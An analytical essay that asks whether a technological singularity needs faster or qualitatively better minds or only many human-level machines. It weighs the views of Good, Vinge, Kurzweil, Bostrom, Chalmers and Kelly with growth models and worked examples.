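# Does a technological singularity need minds faster or better than human, or only many human-level machines?

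## What a singularity is, and what it would mean to "require" something

A technological singularity is a proposed future point at which technical progress becomes so fast that earlier ways of predicting human affairs fail. The idea goes back to the 1950s. Since the 1960s, its proponents have mostly tied it to artificial intelligence, because machines that can do research could also work on improving machines, and each advance may then speed up the next. They disagree about how capable those machines would have to be. Some hold that a singularity needs minds faster or better than any human's. Others think human-equivalent systems would be enough if people ran large numbers of them and linked them together. Each such system would do the intellectual work of one competent person at about that person's speed and quality.

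This disagreement is partly about facts concerning research, computers and growth, and partly about what words mean. The writers who popularized the word "singularity" meant different things by it, and "require" is also ambiguous, so some positions in the debate are true or false by definition.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word first appears in this sense in a second-hand report of a conversation with John von Neumann, a mathematician and one of the founders of modern computing, who died in 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled the conversation in *John von Neumann* (1958), an account of his life and work. It centred on the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Ulam describes the conversation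 in one sentence and mentions no thinking machines, no cause of the acceleration and no date. The sentence follows a remark of von Neumann's that humanity might one day lose its present curiosity about science, so the subject seems to have been civilisation at large. Mathematicians use "essential singularity" for a point near which a function behaves wildly rather than simply growing large, but nothing in the article shows that von Neumann had the technical meaning in mind.

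The British mathematician I. J. Good brought superhuman machines into the discussion with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine that outdid every chemist alive but wrote worse novels than a skilled novelist would not qualify. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good inferred that an ultraintelligent machine would design better ones, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion".

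Good considered a machine of merely human ability but dismissed it because of its cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. He gave no calculation for the factor of two. He was also picturing a single device, and estimated that simulating a whole brain would cost perhaps a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. At that price, there was little reason to ask what a million ordinary machines could do together. Software that anyone can copy at small cost weakens Good's reason for passing over the human-equivalent stage.

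Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, made superhuman minds part of the definition. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) attributes the coming change to the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence. It lists four ways to create them: computers that "awake", large computer networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge expected the event between 2005 and 2030. He argued that our old models would then fail, because greater intelligence would drive progress much faster and create still greater intelligence. He judged that von Neumann's remark concerned normal progress. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it we would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

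Vinge's term "greater-than-human" covers more than a single brilliant machine. He calls a human-like mind that merely runs very fast "weak superhumanity". A network of computers and people can also qualify as greater-than-human, presumably even if no member surpasses a gifted person.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil returned to the pace of change in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005). He describes a future period in which technological change becomes "so rapid, its impact so deep, that human life will be irreversibly transformed". He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every ten years. On that estimate, the twentieth century achieved about as much progress as twenty years would at the rate of the year 2000, and the twenty-first century will achieve about twenty thousand years' worth at that same rate. He credited von Neumann with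 the insight that progress is exponential, although Ulam's sentence refers only to acceleration, which need not be exponential.

Minds are not part of this definition. Kurzweil introduces them two pages later, when he says its most important implication is that technology will match and then vastly exceed the best of human traits. He asks what 1,000 scientists could accomplish if each were 1,000 times more intelligent than scientists today and also worked 1,000 times faster. Because the example combines number, quality and speed, a reader cannot tell which of them the acceleration would need.

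The same chapter also calls the Singularity the culmination of a merger between human thinking and technology, and Kurzweil (2024), in *The Singularity is Nearer*, makes that merger the definition. He expects people to merge with AI through layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, which would give them millions of times the computing power of a biological brain, and he still dates this to around 2045. The 2024 definition requires enlarged minds, whereas a period of very fast change could in principle meet the opening definition of 2005, taken by itself, even if people's brains stayed as they are.

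Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, complained in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that people kept mixing such ideas together. He separated three schools: accelerating change, advocated by Kurzweil; Vinge's event horizon; and Good's intelligence explosion, the school to which Yudkowsky himself belonged. The schools support one another in their modest versions but contradict one another in their bold ones. If technology follows smooth curves, people can date inventions in advance, which they can't do if nobody can foresee what a smarter mind will do. And if machines start to improve machines at the speed of transistors, the old curves no longer hold. Someone who extends the historical trend in computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, is therefore following the first school and contradicting the other two.

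Yudkowsky was right that the three schools conflict, so evidence for one may not support another. Decades of smoothly falling computer prices support the idea of accelerating change but tell us little about whether a machine could set off an intelligence explosion. However, a future in which large numbers of human-level machines speed up research doesn't fit neatly into any of his three schools, because two of them start from minds smarter than ours and the third, accelerating change, doesn't require artificial minds.

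### When a quantity reaches infinity

Mathematicians used the word "singularity" before futurists did. In the simplest case, it means a point where a function grows past every finite value, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. In the strict sense, a technological singularity would occur if some measure of technology passed every finite limit before a definite date.

Exponential growth does not do this. Let A be the quantity and dA/dt the rate at which it increases. If the rate is proportional to the quantity,

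dA/dt = kA,

then A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting amount. The doubling time never changes, and A is finite at every date. Now raise A on the right-hand side to a power r:

dA/dt = kA^r.

If r is greater than 1, doubling A more than doubles its rate of increase. Each doubling then takes less time than the one before, and the times shrink quickly enough to add up to a finite total. The curve reaches infinity at

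t* = 1 / [(r − 1) k A₀^(r−1)].

This is finite-time blow-up, or hyperbolic growth. For example, if A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 per year, both curves begin by growing at 10% a year. The curve with r = 2 blows up in year 10.

| Size of A | Years to reach it, exponential growth (r = 1) | Years to reach it, hyperbolic growth (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.9 | 5 |
| 4 | 13.9 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 20.8 | 8.75 |
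| 16 | 27.7 | 9.38 |
| 1,024 | 69.3 | 9.99 |
| about 1 million | 138.6 | 9.99999 |
| infinity | never | 10 |

In the early years, it would be hard to tell whether growth was exponential or hyperbolic. After three years the exponential curve is at 1.35 and the hyperbolic one is at 1.43, a gap that noisy data would easily hide.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what may follow human-level AI, points out that only hyperbolic growth leads to an actual singularity, although people now use the word for any rapid take-off. The report puts the growth of effective compute (computing power, with better algorithms counted in) at roughly tenfold a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, but the total would never become infinite. Kurzweil does not claim that there will be a singularity in the strict sense. In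 2005 he wrote that growth rates would remain finite, and he now calls the word a metaphor.

Some curves don't fit neatly into either of the table's two sorts of growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, analyses dA/dt = A log A, where A eventually overtakes every exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. In general, if dA/dt = f(A) and f stays positive, the time A takes to go from A₀ to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) over that range, so there is a singularity exactly when the integral is finite. Some curves that aren't hyperbolas meet this condition, such as the solution of dA/dt = e^A, so the "only" in the DeepMind report is slightly too strong.

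A second complication, which has more bearing on machines, is that feedback in AI research comes in rounds. A laboratory builds a system, the system helps to build its successor, and each round may last months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the rounds as separate steps and proves that blow-up then requires the lengths of the rounds to add up to a finite time and the gains to add up to infinity. Otherwise, the size of each gain hardly matters. If the nth round lasts 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, A grows extremely fast but never blows up. If the nth round instead lasts 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, a singularity occurs after about a hundred years. If the rounds have any minimum length, because chips take time to make or models take time to train, blow-up is impossible however clever the machines become. In the literal sense, then, a singularity requires rounds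 of improvement whose length shrinks towards zero. Better minds help only so far as they shorten the rounds or sustain the gains.

According to the Forethought paper, probably no one working in the field expects growth to become infinite. A hyperbolic model may fit growth for a long time, but it must fail before t*. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S-shape, and they add that nobody knows where the bend would come once AI automates AI research. So the dispute over superhuman minds can't be about infinity. Ray Solomonoff was already discussing hyperbolic growth for self-improving AI in 1985. The A in the equations can stand for many things. In some recent models it measures how efficiently AI software runs, while each machine does research about as well as a person. The supply of labour in such models explodes even if no single mind gets better.

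### Three questions inside "require"

The claim that a singularity requires superhuman minds may be about the word, meaning that an event without such minds does not deserve the name. It may instead be causal, meaning that runaway progress cannot start until such minds exist. Or it may mean only that the process will produce such minds sooner or later, which is a prediction and hardly a requirement, though the two are easy to confuse.

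In an invented case, a company runs a million human-equivalent researchers, and in three years they achieve what ordinary science would have achieved in a century. In the fourth year they build a machine that outthinks every living person. Superhuman minds resulted from this process but did not start it. The singularity probably began during the first three years by Kurzweil's opening definition of 2005, and in the fourth year by Vinge's. But Vinge lets a network count as a superhuman entity, so a million researchers in close enough contact might qualify from the first day.

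Now suppose that the fourth year never comes, and the company stops at its century of progress. Vinge would call the outcome a glut of technical riches, and no discovery about machines could prove him wrong, because he is applying his own definition. But when he describes the riches as "never properly absorbed", he is also guessing how quickly societies take up inventions. He assumes that ordinary minds could not put the riches to use as fast as they arrived, and so, presumably, that human life would stay recognisable. He might be wrong about this, and he offers no argument for the claim where he makes it.

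Good argues that an ultraintelligent machine would be sufficient to cause an intelligence explosion. Apart from the remark about cost, he does not address whether something less would also be enough. In his account, people build the first ultraintelligent machine, so ordinary minds can produce a better one at least once. Vinge similarly writes that if machines can equal humans, more intelligent beings will follow shortly afterwards. Neither denies that there may be a stage of human-equivalent machines, but they expect it to be short and do not ask how much a large population of those machines might get done in the meantime.

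All three authors expect superhuman minds as an outcome. Someone who thinks many human-level machines are enough to start a singularity could expect them too, because designing better minds is one of the jobs those machines would take on. But growth might level off before the machines succeeded. If a singularity is defined by the pace of change, one could then have happened without superhuman minds.

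In the table below, "open" means that the definition leaves the answer to argument and evidence.

| Definition | Are superhuman minds part of the definition? | Must they exist before the process can start? | Do they come out of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, as Ulam reported him: accelerating progress | No, so whether a singularity needs them is open | Open: the report gives no cause | Open |
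| Good: intelligence explosion | Yes: machines leave human intelligence far behind | They are enough to start it; Good does not show that nothing less would do | Yes |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence | Yes, by fiat | Yes: they are the cause of the change | Yes, and more intelligent ones after them |
| Kurzweil, 2005, opening definition: pace and depth of change | No, so whether a singularity needs them is open | Open: the acceleration has so far run on human minds | Kurzweil expects so |
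| Kurzweil, 2024: merger with AI | Yes: human minds that AI has enlarged | No: trends in computing, biology and engineering lead up to them | Yes: their arrival is the event |
| Finite-time blow-up: a quantity reaches infinity at a definite date | No: any growing quantity will do | Open: it depends on what grows and on how short the rounds can get | Open |

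## Faster, more numerous or better: three ways to exceed a human

Machines could surpass people by thinking human thoughts very quickly, by working in enormous numbers, or by having thoughts that no person could have. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named these speed, collective and quality superintelligence in chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014). Someone who says a singularity requires superhuman minds may mean any of the three, and an argument for one may not support another.

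### Bostrom's forms and Vinge's

A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to the EA Forum wiki entry *Speed superintelligence*. Bostrom's simplest example, reproduced in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), is a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a brain detailed enough to think as the brain does, running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The outside world would seem almost frozen. Bostrom imagines the faster mind watching a friend's dropped teacup fall towards the carpet for "several hours", which is slightly too long. A fall of one metre takes about 0.45 seconds, which would feel like an hour and a quarter at 10,000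 times human speed.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* gives Bostrom's condition that the system's overall performance across many very general domains must vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, says such a system is best at work that can be split into parts and done in parallel, and that it improves by gaining members or organising them better.

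A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (EA Forum, *Quality superintelligence*). It can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, and it need not be better or faster at the work they can do. Bostrom compares the difference to the gap between people and other animals, or between people who have a certain mental capacity and people who lack it. In principle, a person with enough paper and time could carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, and so work out anything a computer can, but in practice they would die long before finishing. Some of what looks like quality may therefore be speed and memory.

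Vinge had already drawn part of this distinction in 1993. He calls a human-like mind that merely runs fast "weak superhumanity". To illustrate it, he asks readers to imagine being locked in their homes by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, they would surely find a way out. He adds that such a mind would probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time, which is plausible because one week would feel like about 19,000 years. "Strong superhumanity" involves more than speed. Vinge found it hard to say what that would be like, but he doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life.

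Vinge's weak superhumanity is the same as Bostrom's speed superintelligence. His strong superhumanity is close to Bostrom's quality superintelligence, although Vinge expected a strongly superhuman mind to be a society of cooperating parts, some of them very competent. Neither of Vinge's terms fits a large group of ordinary minds that merely work together, although his networks that "wake up" come close.

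Bostrom also distinguishes a system's "direct reach", what it can do itself, from its "indirect reach", what it can do by first building something else. According to *Superintelligence 5*, he holds that the three forms differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others. If so, no form is necessary in the long run, and the dispute about singularities is about which form can start the process and how long the others would then take to appear. He may be wrong about groups. If building a better mind takes an idea that no member can have, adding members may not help unless they can build one by trial and error.

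### What "human-equivalent" leaves open

All these comparisons use an ordinary human mind as the unit, so the unit needs a definition. One way to define it is by output. Choose a person and a list of tasks, and for each task i let

r_i = (acceptable work the machine does in an hour) / (acceptable work the person does in an hour).

A human-equivalent system has an r of about 1 on every task on the list. A speed superintelligence has a large r, say 100, on all of them. A group of N human-equivalent systems may together do up to N times the work of one person. A qualitatively better system can do acceptable work on some tasks where a person would produce none in any number of hours, so calculating r for those tasks would mean dividing by zero.

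When the work is research, it matters a lot which human the machines are compared with. The median adult cannot design computer chips, so a million machines equal to the median adult would not be a million chip designers. The argument that numbers would be enough works only if the machines equal professional researchers, at least in the fields that keep progress going.

A system can be superhuman through breadth alone, even if it never beats an expert at any single task. No person is an expert in tax law, topology, organic chemistry and Korean poetry at once. Genewein and colleagues accept that a machine that only matched experts across a broad range of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence.

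The definition omits cost. A machine that matches a chemist but costs a billion dollars an hour to run is human-equivalent, but nobody will run a million of them. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and software cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years and just under $1,000 in ten.

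The number of minds one computer could run is also uncertain. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) estimated the computing power of a brain at between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. For the high figure, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. The low figure comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who scaled up from the computing power needed to match the human retina. On these estimates, a computer that performs 10^17 operations per second could run from one to a thousand human-equivalent minds.

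### A thousand ordinary minds or ten fast ones

Suppose that it can run a thousand at human speed, and that its owner can instead choose to run ten minds at 100 times human speed. In symbols, the choice is between N = 1,000 with s = 1 and N = 10 with s = 100. The product Ns is 1,000 either way, so the computer does 24,000 hours of human-equivalent thinking a day in both arrangements. (Real hardware may not allow such a free exchange, because some computers can add parallel work more easily than they can speed up a single line of thought.)

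The owner has 1,000 jobs. Each job takes one mind 2,000 hours, about a working year for a person, and no two minds can share a job. The machines don't sleep. Each mind also writes one page of findings for every day it experiences, and all the others read it.

| | 1,000 minds at human speed | 10 minds at 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking done per calendar day | 24,000 hours | 24,000 hours |
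| Time until the first jobs are finished | 83 days | 20 hours |
| Time until all 1,000 jobs are finished | 83 days | 83 days |
| Pairs of minds that might need to talk | 499,500 | 45 |
| Pages each mind must read per day that it experiences | 999 | 9 |
| Experience each mind gains in a calendar year | 1 year | 100 years |

The fast minds finish the whole pile no sooner than the slow ones, but they have ten answers by the end of the first day and can use them to decide which of the other jobs are worth doing. If there were only ten jobs, the fast minds would finish in 20 hours, while ten of the slow minds would need 83 days and the other 990 would sit idle.

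Memory differs as well. After a year, each fast mind has a century of its own work to draw on, and can use a fact from the third decade to solve a puzzle from the ninth. The thousand slow minds have the same total experience, but the fact and the puzzle are probably in different minds, and someone has to notice the connection. However, a mind of human capacity may not be able to make good use of a century of memories. Vinge thought that after a few thousand years, a mind whose capacity never grew would look more like "a repeating tape loop than a person".

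*Superintelligence 5* suggests that a comparable fast system can do anything a collective can do, at least as well. In the example, each fast mind could do the jobs of 100 slow ones in turn, but no arrangement of slow minds could finish a single 2,000-hour job in a day. Groups of people do gain from their members' different knowledge and habits of thought, but according to the guide, one fast system could try different approaches at different times. That seems right if the system can change its approach, which a mind of fixed temperament might be unable to do. At equal totals, speed is better than number for pure thinking, though not necessarily for work that has to wait on the outside world.

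So far, the thousand minds have behaved like a thousand people in separate offices. Digital minds would have other options. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that they gain from more computing power and biological minds do not:

- They can take in and give out information faster. Today's language models can read several books in seconds.
- They can think faster, by running steps more quickly or by following more lines of thought at once.
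- They can hold more in memory.
- They can move from one computer to another.
- People can copy them perfectly, including everything they have learned.
- They can pool their experience. Identical systems can even share the raw adjustments that learning makes to their neural networks.

Copying digital minds and pooling what they learn would change the table. A thousand copies of a trained engineer need no years of training, and if they can all absorb what one of them learned, most of the 999 pages become unnecessary. Pooling has limits, since a record of somebody else's decisions may not contain what a system needs to learn to make such decisions itself. Even so, a thousand digital minds of ordinary ability would have an advantage that no human team has. People who argue that many human-level machines would be enough usually rely partly on copying and shared memory, which are not human-level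 abilities.

### Hard cases

Large companies already do things that no individual could. AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* gives the examples of designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once. But no number of employees will write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second a move. In 1998, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do badly at many things a person does easily. Nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. A company can also react more slowly than its members. *Superintelligence 5* points out that when someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can react at once, but the company applied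 its own intelligence months or years earlier, when it designed the shop's procedures.

Human civilisation is a more awkward case for Bostrom's 2014 definition, which requires a collective superintelligence to outstrip every current cognitive system. Civilisation is arguably the largest of these systems and cannot outstrip itself, so it fails. Today's civilisation might pass, though, if we compare it with that of the year 1000. Because the definition is relative to the systems that exist when someone applies it, a network of machines that qualifies in one decade might look like an ordinary institution a few decades later.

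A machine might reason exactly as well as a person but ten times more slowly. Vinge mentioned such a machine in passing, as a farfetched way to get human equivalence from weak hardware. Measured by output per hour, it has an r of 0.1 and is not human-equivalent. Ten of them would match one person on work that divides neatly, but a 2,000-hour job that a single mind had to do would take more than two years, no matter how many machines were available. A slow genius that made discoveries no human could make, but needed ten years for what a human-speed genius could do in one, would fit none of Bostrom's forms, because his quality superintelligence must be at least as fast as a person. Such a machine would still matter a great deal if a singularity depends on better ideas.

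The AI models of 2026 are even harder to place. Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which AI translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They also say that current models are clearly weak at learning from experience after training, handling very long inputs and planning robustly. Such a model's r is far above 1 on some tasks and close to 0 on others, so its average r can mislead. Suppose a project has ten stages, each of which takes a person one hour, and a machine is 100 times faster than the person at nine of them but ten times slower at the last. The machine's average r is 90, but it needs just over ten hours for the project, slightly longer than the person. If the person does the last stage, the two of them finish in about 65 minutes. Whether such a model counts as superhuman therefore depends on who is allowed to do the tasks it does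 badly.

### DeepMind's bar for superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as intelligent as one median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things, because current models already exceed people in many respects. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) requires superhuman ability in virtually every field of human activity, so AlphaGo, which beats people only at the board game Go, does not qualify.

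They set the bar for ASI against groups rather than individuals. An ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it should do so in less time, perhaps a tenth as long or less. The experts may use only the technology and learning available in 2010. Otherwise the bar would rise with every new tool, and the experts could in theory always win by building an ASI and asking it for the answer. They also considered calling a system an ASI once a large group of humans could add nothing to its performance, but dropped the idea, partly because it might set the bar much higher if people became far more capable with AI's help.

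Many machines at human speed could go some way towards meeting this bar. Ten thousand experts who each work 2,000 hours a year for ten years put in 200 million hours. A machine that never stops works 8,760 hours a year, so about 23,000 expert-level machines at human speed could put in the same hours in one year, a small number by the standards of the debate. This assumes that the work divides as well among 23,000 machines in one year as among 10,000 people in ten. If the problem contains one chain of reasoning that occupied a single expert for the whole decade, or 20,000 hours, a machine would have to think 2.3 times as fast as the expert to complete it in a year, however many other machines were working on the problem. An ASI must succeed at virtually all tasks, and some of them probably contain chains like this, so the time limit in the definition implicitly requires thinking somewhat faster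 than a human.

Genewein and colleagues nevertheless think that scale could carry AGI to ASI. They imagine "millions or billions of instances that each run orders of magnitude faster", and they find it hard to argue that this would fall short of ASI, even if each instance stayed at human level. For them, the central question is whether the growth in computing can last long enough. Their argument doesn't require any instance to have better thoughts than a person, but it relies on speed as well as numbers, since a mind that runs orders of magnitude faster than a human is a speed superintelligence.

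Without the extra speed, the claim is weaker. The world already has about eight billion human minds working at human speed, and ASI would have to outperform the best group that anyone could recruit from among them. A billion machines equal to the median person would need some advantage over that group besides headcount. They might coordinate better, share what they learned, or all work on one problem, which humanity never does. Elsewhere, Genewein and colleagues argue that even without faster instances, more computing power would be enough to reach ASI if groups of AGI systems can become superhuman "simply due to scale". No single machine would have to be a genius. They say the main question is which kinds of problem such groups could solve, and they treat the organisation of these groups as a separate route to ASI.

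### Whether there is a human level

The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the scale that all these definitions use. *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (Kelly, 2017) argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it lacks other mental abilities. A calculator is exceptionally good at arithmetic. On this view, human intelligence is a particular set of abilities that evolved to keep one species alive, and there is no reason to treat it as a level on a scale. Kelly adds that engineers always face trade-offs. Machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task, and he expects the same of artificial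 minds.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that one mind can be more intelligent than another by being superior in every dimension of intelligence. It gives the example of playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, hitting and other skills. Every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at the job than the post's author because each is better at every one of those skills. The post concludes that if machine intelligence stays multi-dimensional, machines will pass people gradually, in one dimension after another. A reader objected in the comments that we know the component skills of a centre fielder but have no equally good list for intelligence.

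The baseball example shows that Kelly is wrong to call the comparison meaningless, but it settles only cases where one mind dominates the other. When each mind is better at something, as with a person and a 2026 model, any overall ranking depends on how much weight each ability gets. Genewein and colleagues use a formal measure, the Legg-Hutter score, as a guide, though they say they do not use it literally. The score averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, giving simpler tasks more weight. This puts every mind on one scale, but the weights are still a choice. So Kelly is probably right that "human level" does not refer to a single point.

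The debate about singularities doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. It depends on whether a machine can do particular jobs, such as writing software, designing chips or planning experiments, and people can compare output on those jobs without agreeing on what intelligence is. Comparisons of speed and number are simpler still. If a computer runs the same mind 100 times faster, or runs 100 copies of it, the abilities stay the same, so there is no need to rank different ones. Kelly's own list of possible minds includes a human-like mind that is merely faster, a mind that can clone itself exactly, and a global supermind made of millions of dumb ones. His objection applies mainly to quality, where the two minds being compared differ in kind. If he is right about trade-offs, the machines that outdo humanity will be a large collection of specialists rather than one machine that does everything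 better.

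## Whether the minds themselves must be better than human

The strongest claim about what a singularity requires is that some of the machines must have better thoughts than ours. A fast mind, or a large group of minds, may never have a thought that a person could not have had. Good gave the classic argument for the power of machines with better thoughts, and Vinge and Yudkowsky supported the idea by comparing people with animals. David Deutsch, a physicist and a founder of quantum computing, denies that any kind of mind could understand what people cannot.

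### Where Good needs a better machine

Good put his argument in two sentences and left out a step, which the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied. In full, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine does every kind of intellectual work far better than any person.
2. Designing machines is intellectual work.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design a better machine than any person could.
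4. People designed this machine, so it is no better than the best machine people can design.
5. So it can design a machine better than itself.
6. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and to the successor's successor.

The machine has to be better than people at step 3. Write q(M) for the quality of a machine M, and D(x) for the quality of the best machine that x can design. People built M, so q(M) ≤ D(people). If M is a better designer than people are, then D(M) > D(people), so D(M) > q(M). If M is only as good a designer as people are, then D(M) = D(people) ≥ q(M), so the best machine M can design is only as good as the best one people can design. That machine might be M itself, in which case M can't design anything better.

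But a machine that only equals its designers could still improve on their design. Engineers seldom build the best machine they can, and the first model of anything has faults that its designers could correct, so an equal machine could correct them too. D can also change while the kind of mind stays the same. An engineer in 2000 could design a far better computer than an engineer in 1960, with the same sort of brain but better tools and forty years of other people's discoveries. Good treats design skill as a property of a mind, although much of it comes from the knowledge and equipment available to that mind. Machines equal to people could therefore go on improving machines, as people have done for decades, but Good's reasoning gives no grounds for expecting those improvements to speed up.

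Good's argument, as he stated it, also has a gap. He compares the machine with "any man however clever", but large teams design computers. Suppose that 5,000 engineers spent three years on the machine, or 15,000 engineer-years, and that it does the work of ten of its best designers. It is far better than any man, yet it would need 1,500 years to repeat the project alone. To close the gap, the machine must be better than an entire industry, or there must be many copies of it. If the work divided perfectly, 1,500 copies could repeat the project in a year, as could 15,000 machines that only equal a human engineer. So even Good's argument for superhuman quality probably relies on having many machines in practice.

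An earlier version of the argument, in Good's *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), did not require a machine that surpassed people at everything. Good expected an explosion once a machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, was "good enough" to design an even better one. He also thought that no artificial brain would be really useful until it came close to a "critical size", so the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many superb ones. But computers were useful long before any of them could design a successor unaided. His reason for expecting a short transition has therefore failed, although the threshold may still exist.

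### From human level to AI++

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that it starts with machines of ordinary ability. He uses three terms:

- AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

He then argues that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. Each claim holds only "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, shortages, lack of interest or deliberate prevention. He thinks these are more likely to stop the process than anything in the nature of intelligence. In support of the first claim, he argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers,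 who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he gave it a better than even chance before 2100.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction makes human-level minds but is not obviously extendible, since, as he observes, having better sex doesn't make people's children more intelligent. Brain emulation has the same weakness, because once a copy of a brain is accurate, a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution do seem extendible, because engineers can usually improve a program, a learning algorithm or a selection process.

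Today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, which is on the favourable side of this division, and developers have extended it many times. Extensions below human level are only weak evidence that the method will keep working above it. Chalmers grants that an opponent could suggest humans may be at a peak from which no easy path leads upwards, but he finds this unlikely because it would be surprising if evolution had just reached an upper limit. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible forever. Two years after the original article, Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that a small, finite extension is enough. He is right, but the extension still has to cover the upper half of the human range, since he sets AI at the level of an average person and AI+ above the cleverest.

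The role of human-level machines depends on how they were built. If the method is extendible, they need not do any work, because their existence proves that the method reaches human level, and the people who built them can extend it. If the first human-level machines are emulated brains, their labour matters much more, because someone has to find another method. Chalmers suggests that emulations running on faster hardware, or in large clusters, might create AI+ much sooner than people could without them. In both cases the human-level machines come first and lead to superhuman ones. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define an intelligence explosion in the same order, with human-level AI leading fairly rapidly to systems whose capabilities far surpass those of humanity as a whole.

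The third step, from AI+ to AI++, then requires superhuman machines. Chalmers relies on what he calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 49th generation will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But if each improvement allows only one half as large, going from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above where it began.

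Chalmers thinks shrinking gains may be the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he doubts that they would be so severe. He says that Alan Turing's design ability was only slightly greater than an average person's, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person would design "nothing of importance". This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Turing also had mathematical training, able colleagues and the electronics of the 1940s, and because Chalmers picked him for having succeeded. We also can't infer from it how much a machine slightly better than Turing would have added. Chalmers also replies that a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have some of the same effects. He counts speed separately from intelligence, so a person sped up a million times would not be AI+ by his definition.

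The loop Chalmers describes requires one ability that helps to create more of itself, perhaps skill at programming, and some connection between that ability and the others that people care about. It does not require all-round superiority or an agreed measure of intelligence. Chalmers allows that the loop could in principle begin below human level, with a system that was poor at most things but able to improve itself, though he knew of no clear case of such a system. The loop can therefore start without a superhuman machine, but what he calls a singularity is the explosion of intelligence itself, which includes superhuman minds by definition.

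### A dog's thousand years

Chalmers assumes that intelligence above ours would make a large difference. Vinge tried to suggest what that difference might be like by imagining a dog's mind that runs very fast for a thousand years and still reaches no human insight.

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch describes a dog caught in a bush. The dog shakes itself until it comes free or doesn't, because it has no concept of making matters worse for a moment in order to get out. He is probably right about dogs. A faster dog would only shake itself sooner, and a million dogs would not come up with the idea of backing out. Speed lets a mind reach the thoughts it can already have more quickly, but neither speed nor numbers can supply a kind of thought that is missing.

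Vinge's comparison with dogs bears on singularities only if some important insights are as far beyond us as ours are beyond a dog, and runaway progress depends on those insights. He offers no direct evidence for either claim. People have designed every computer so far using human thinking, and there is no sign yet that the next improvement needs any other kind.

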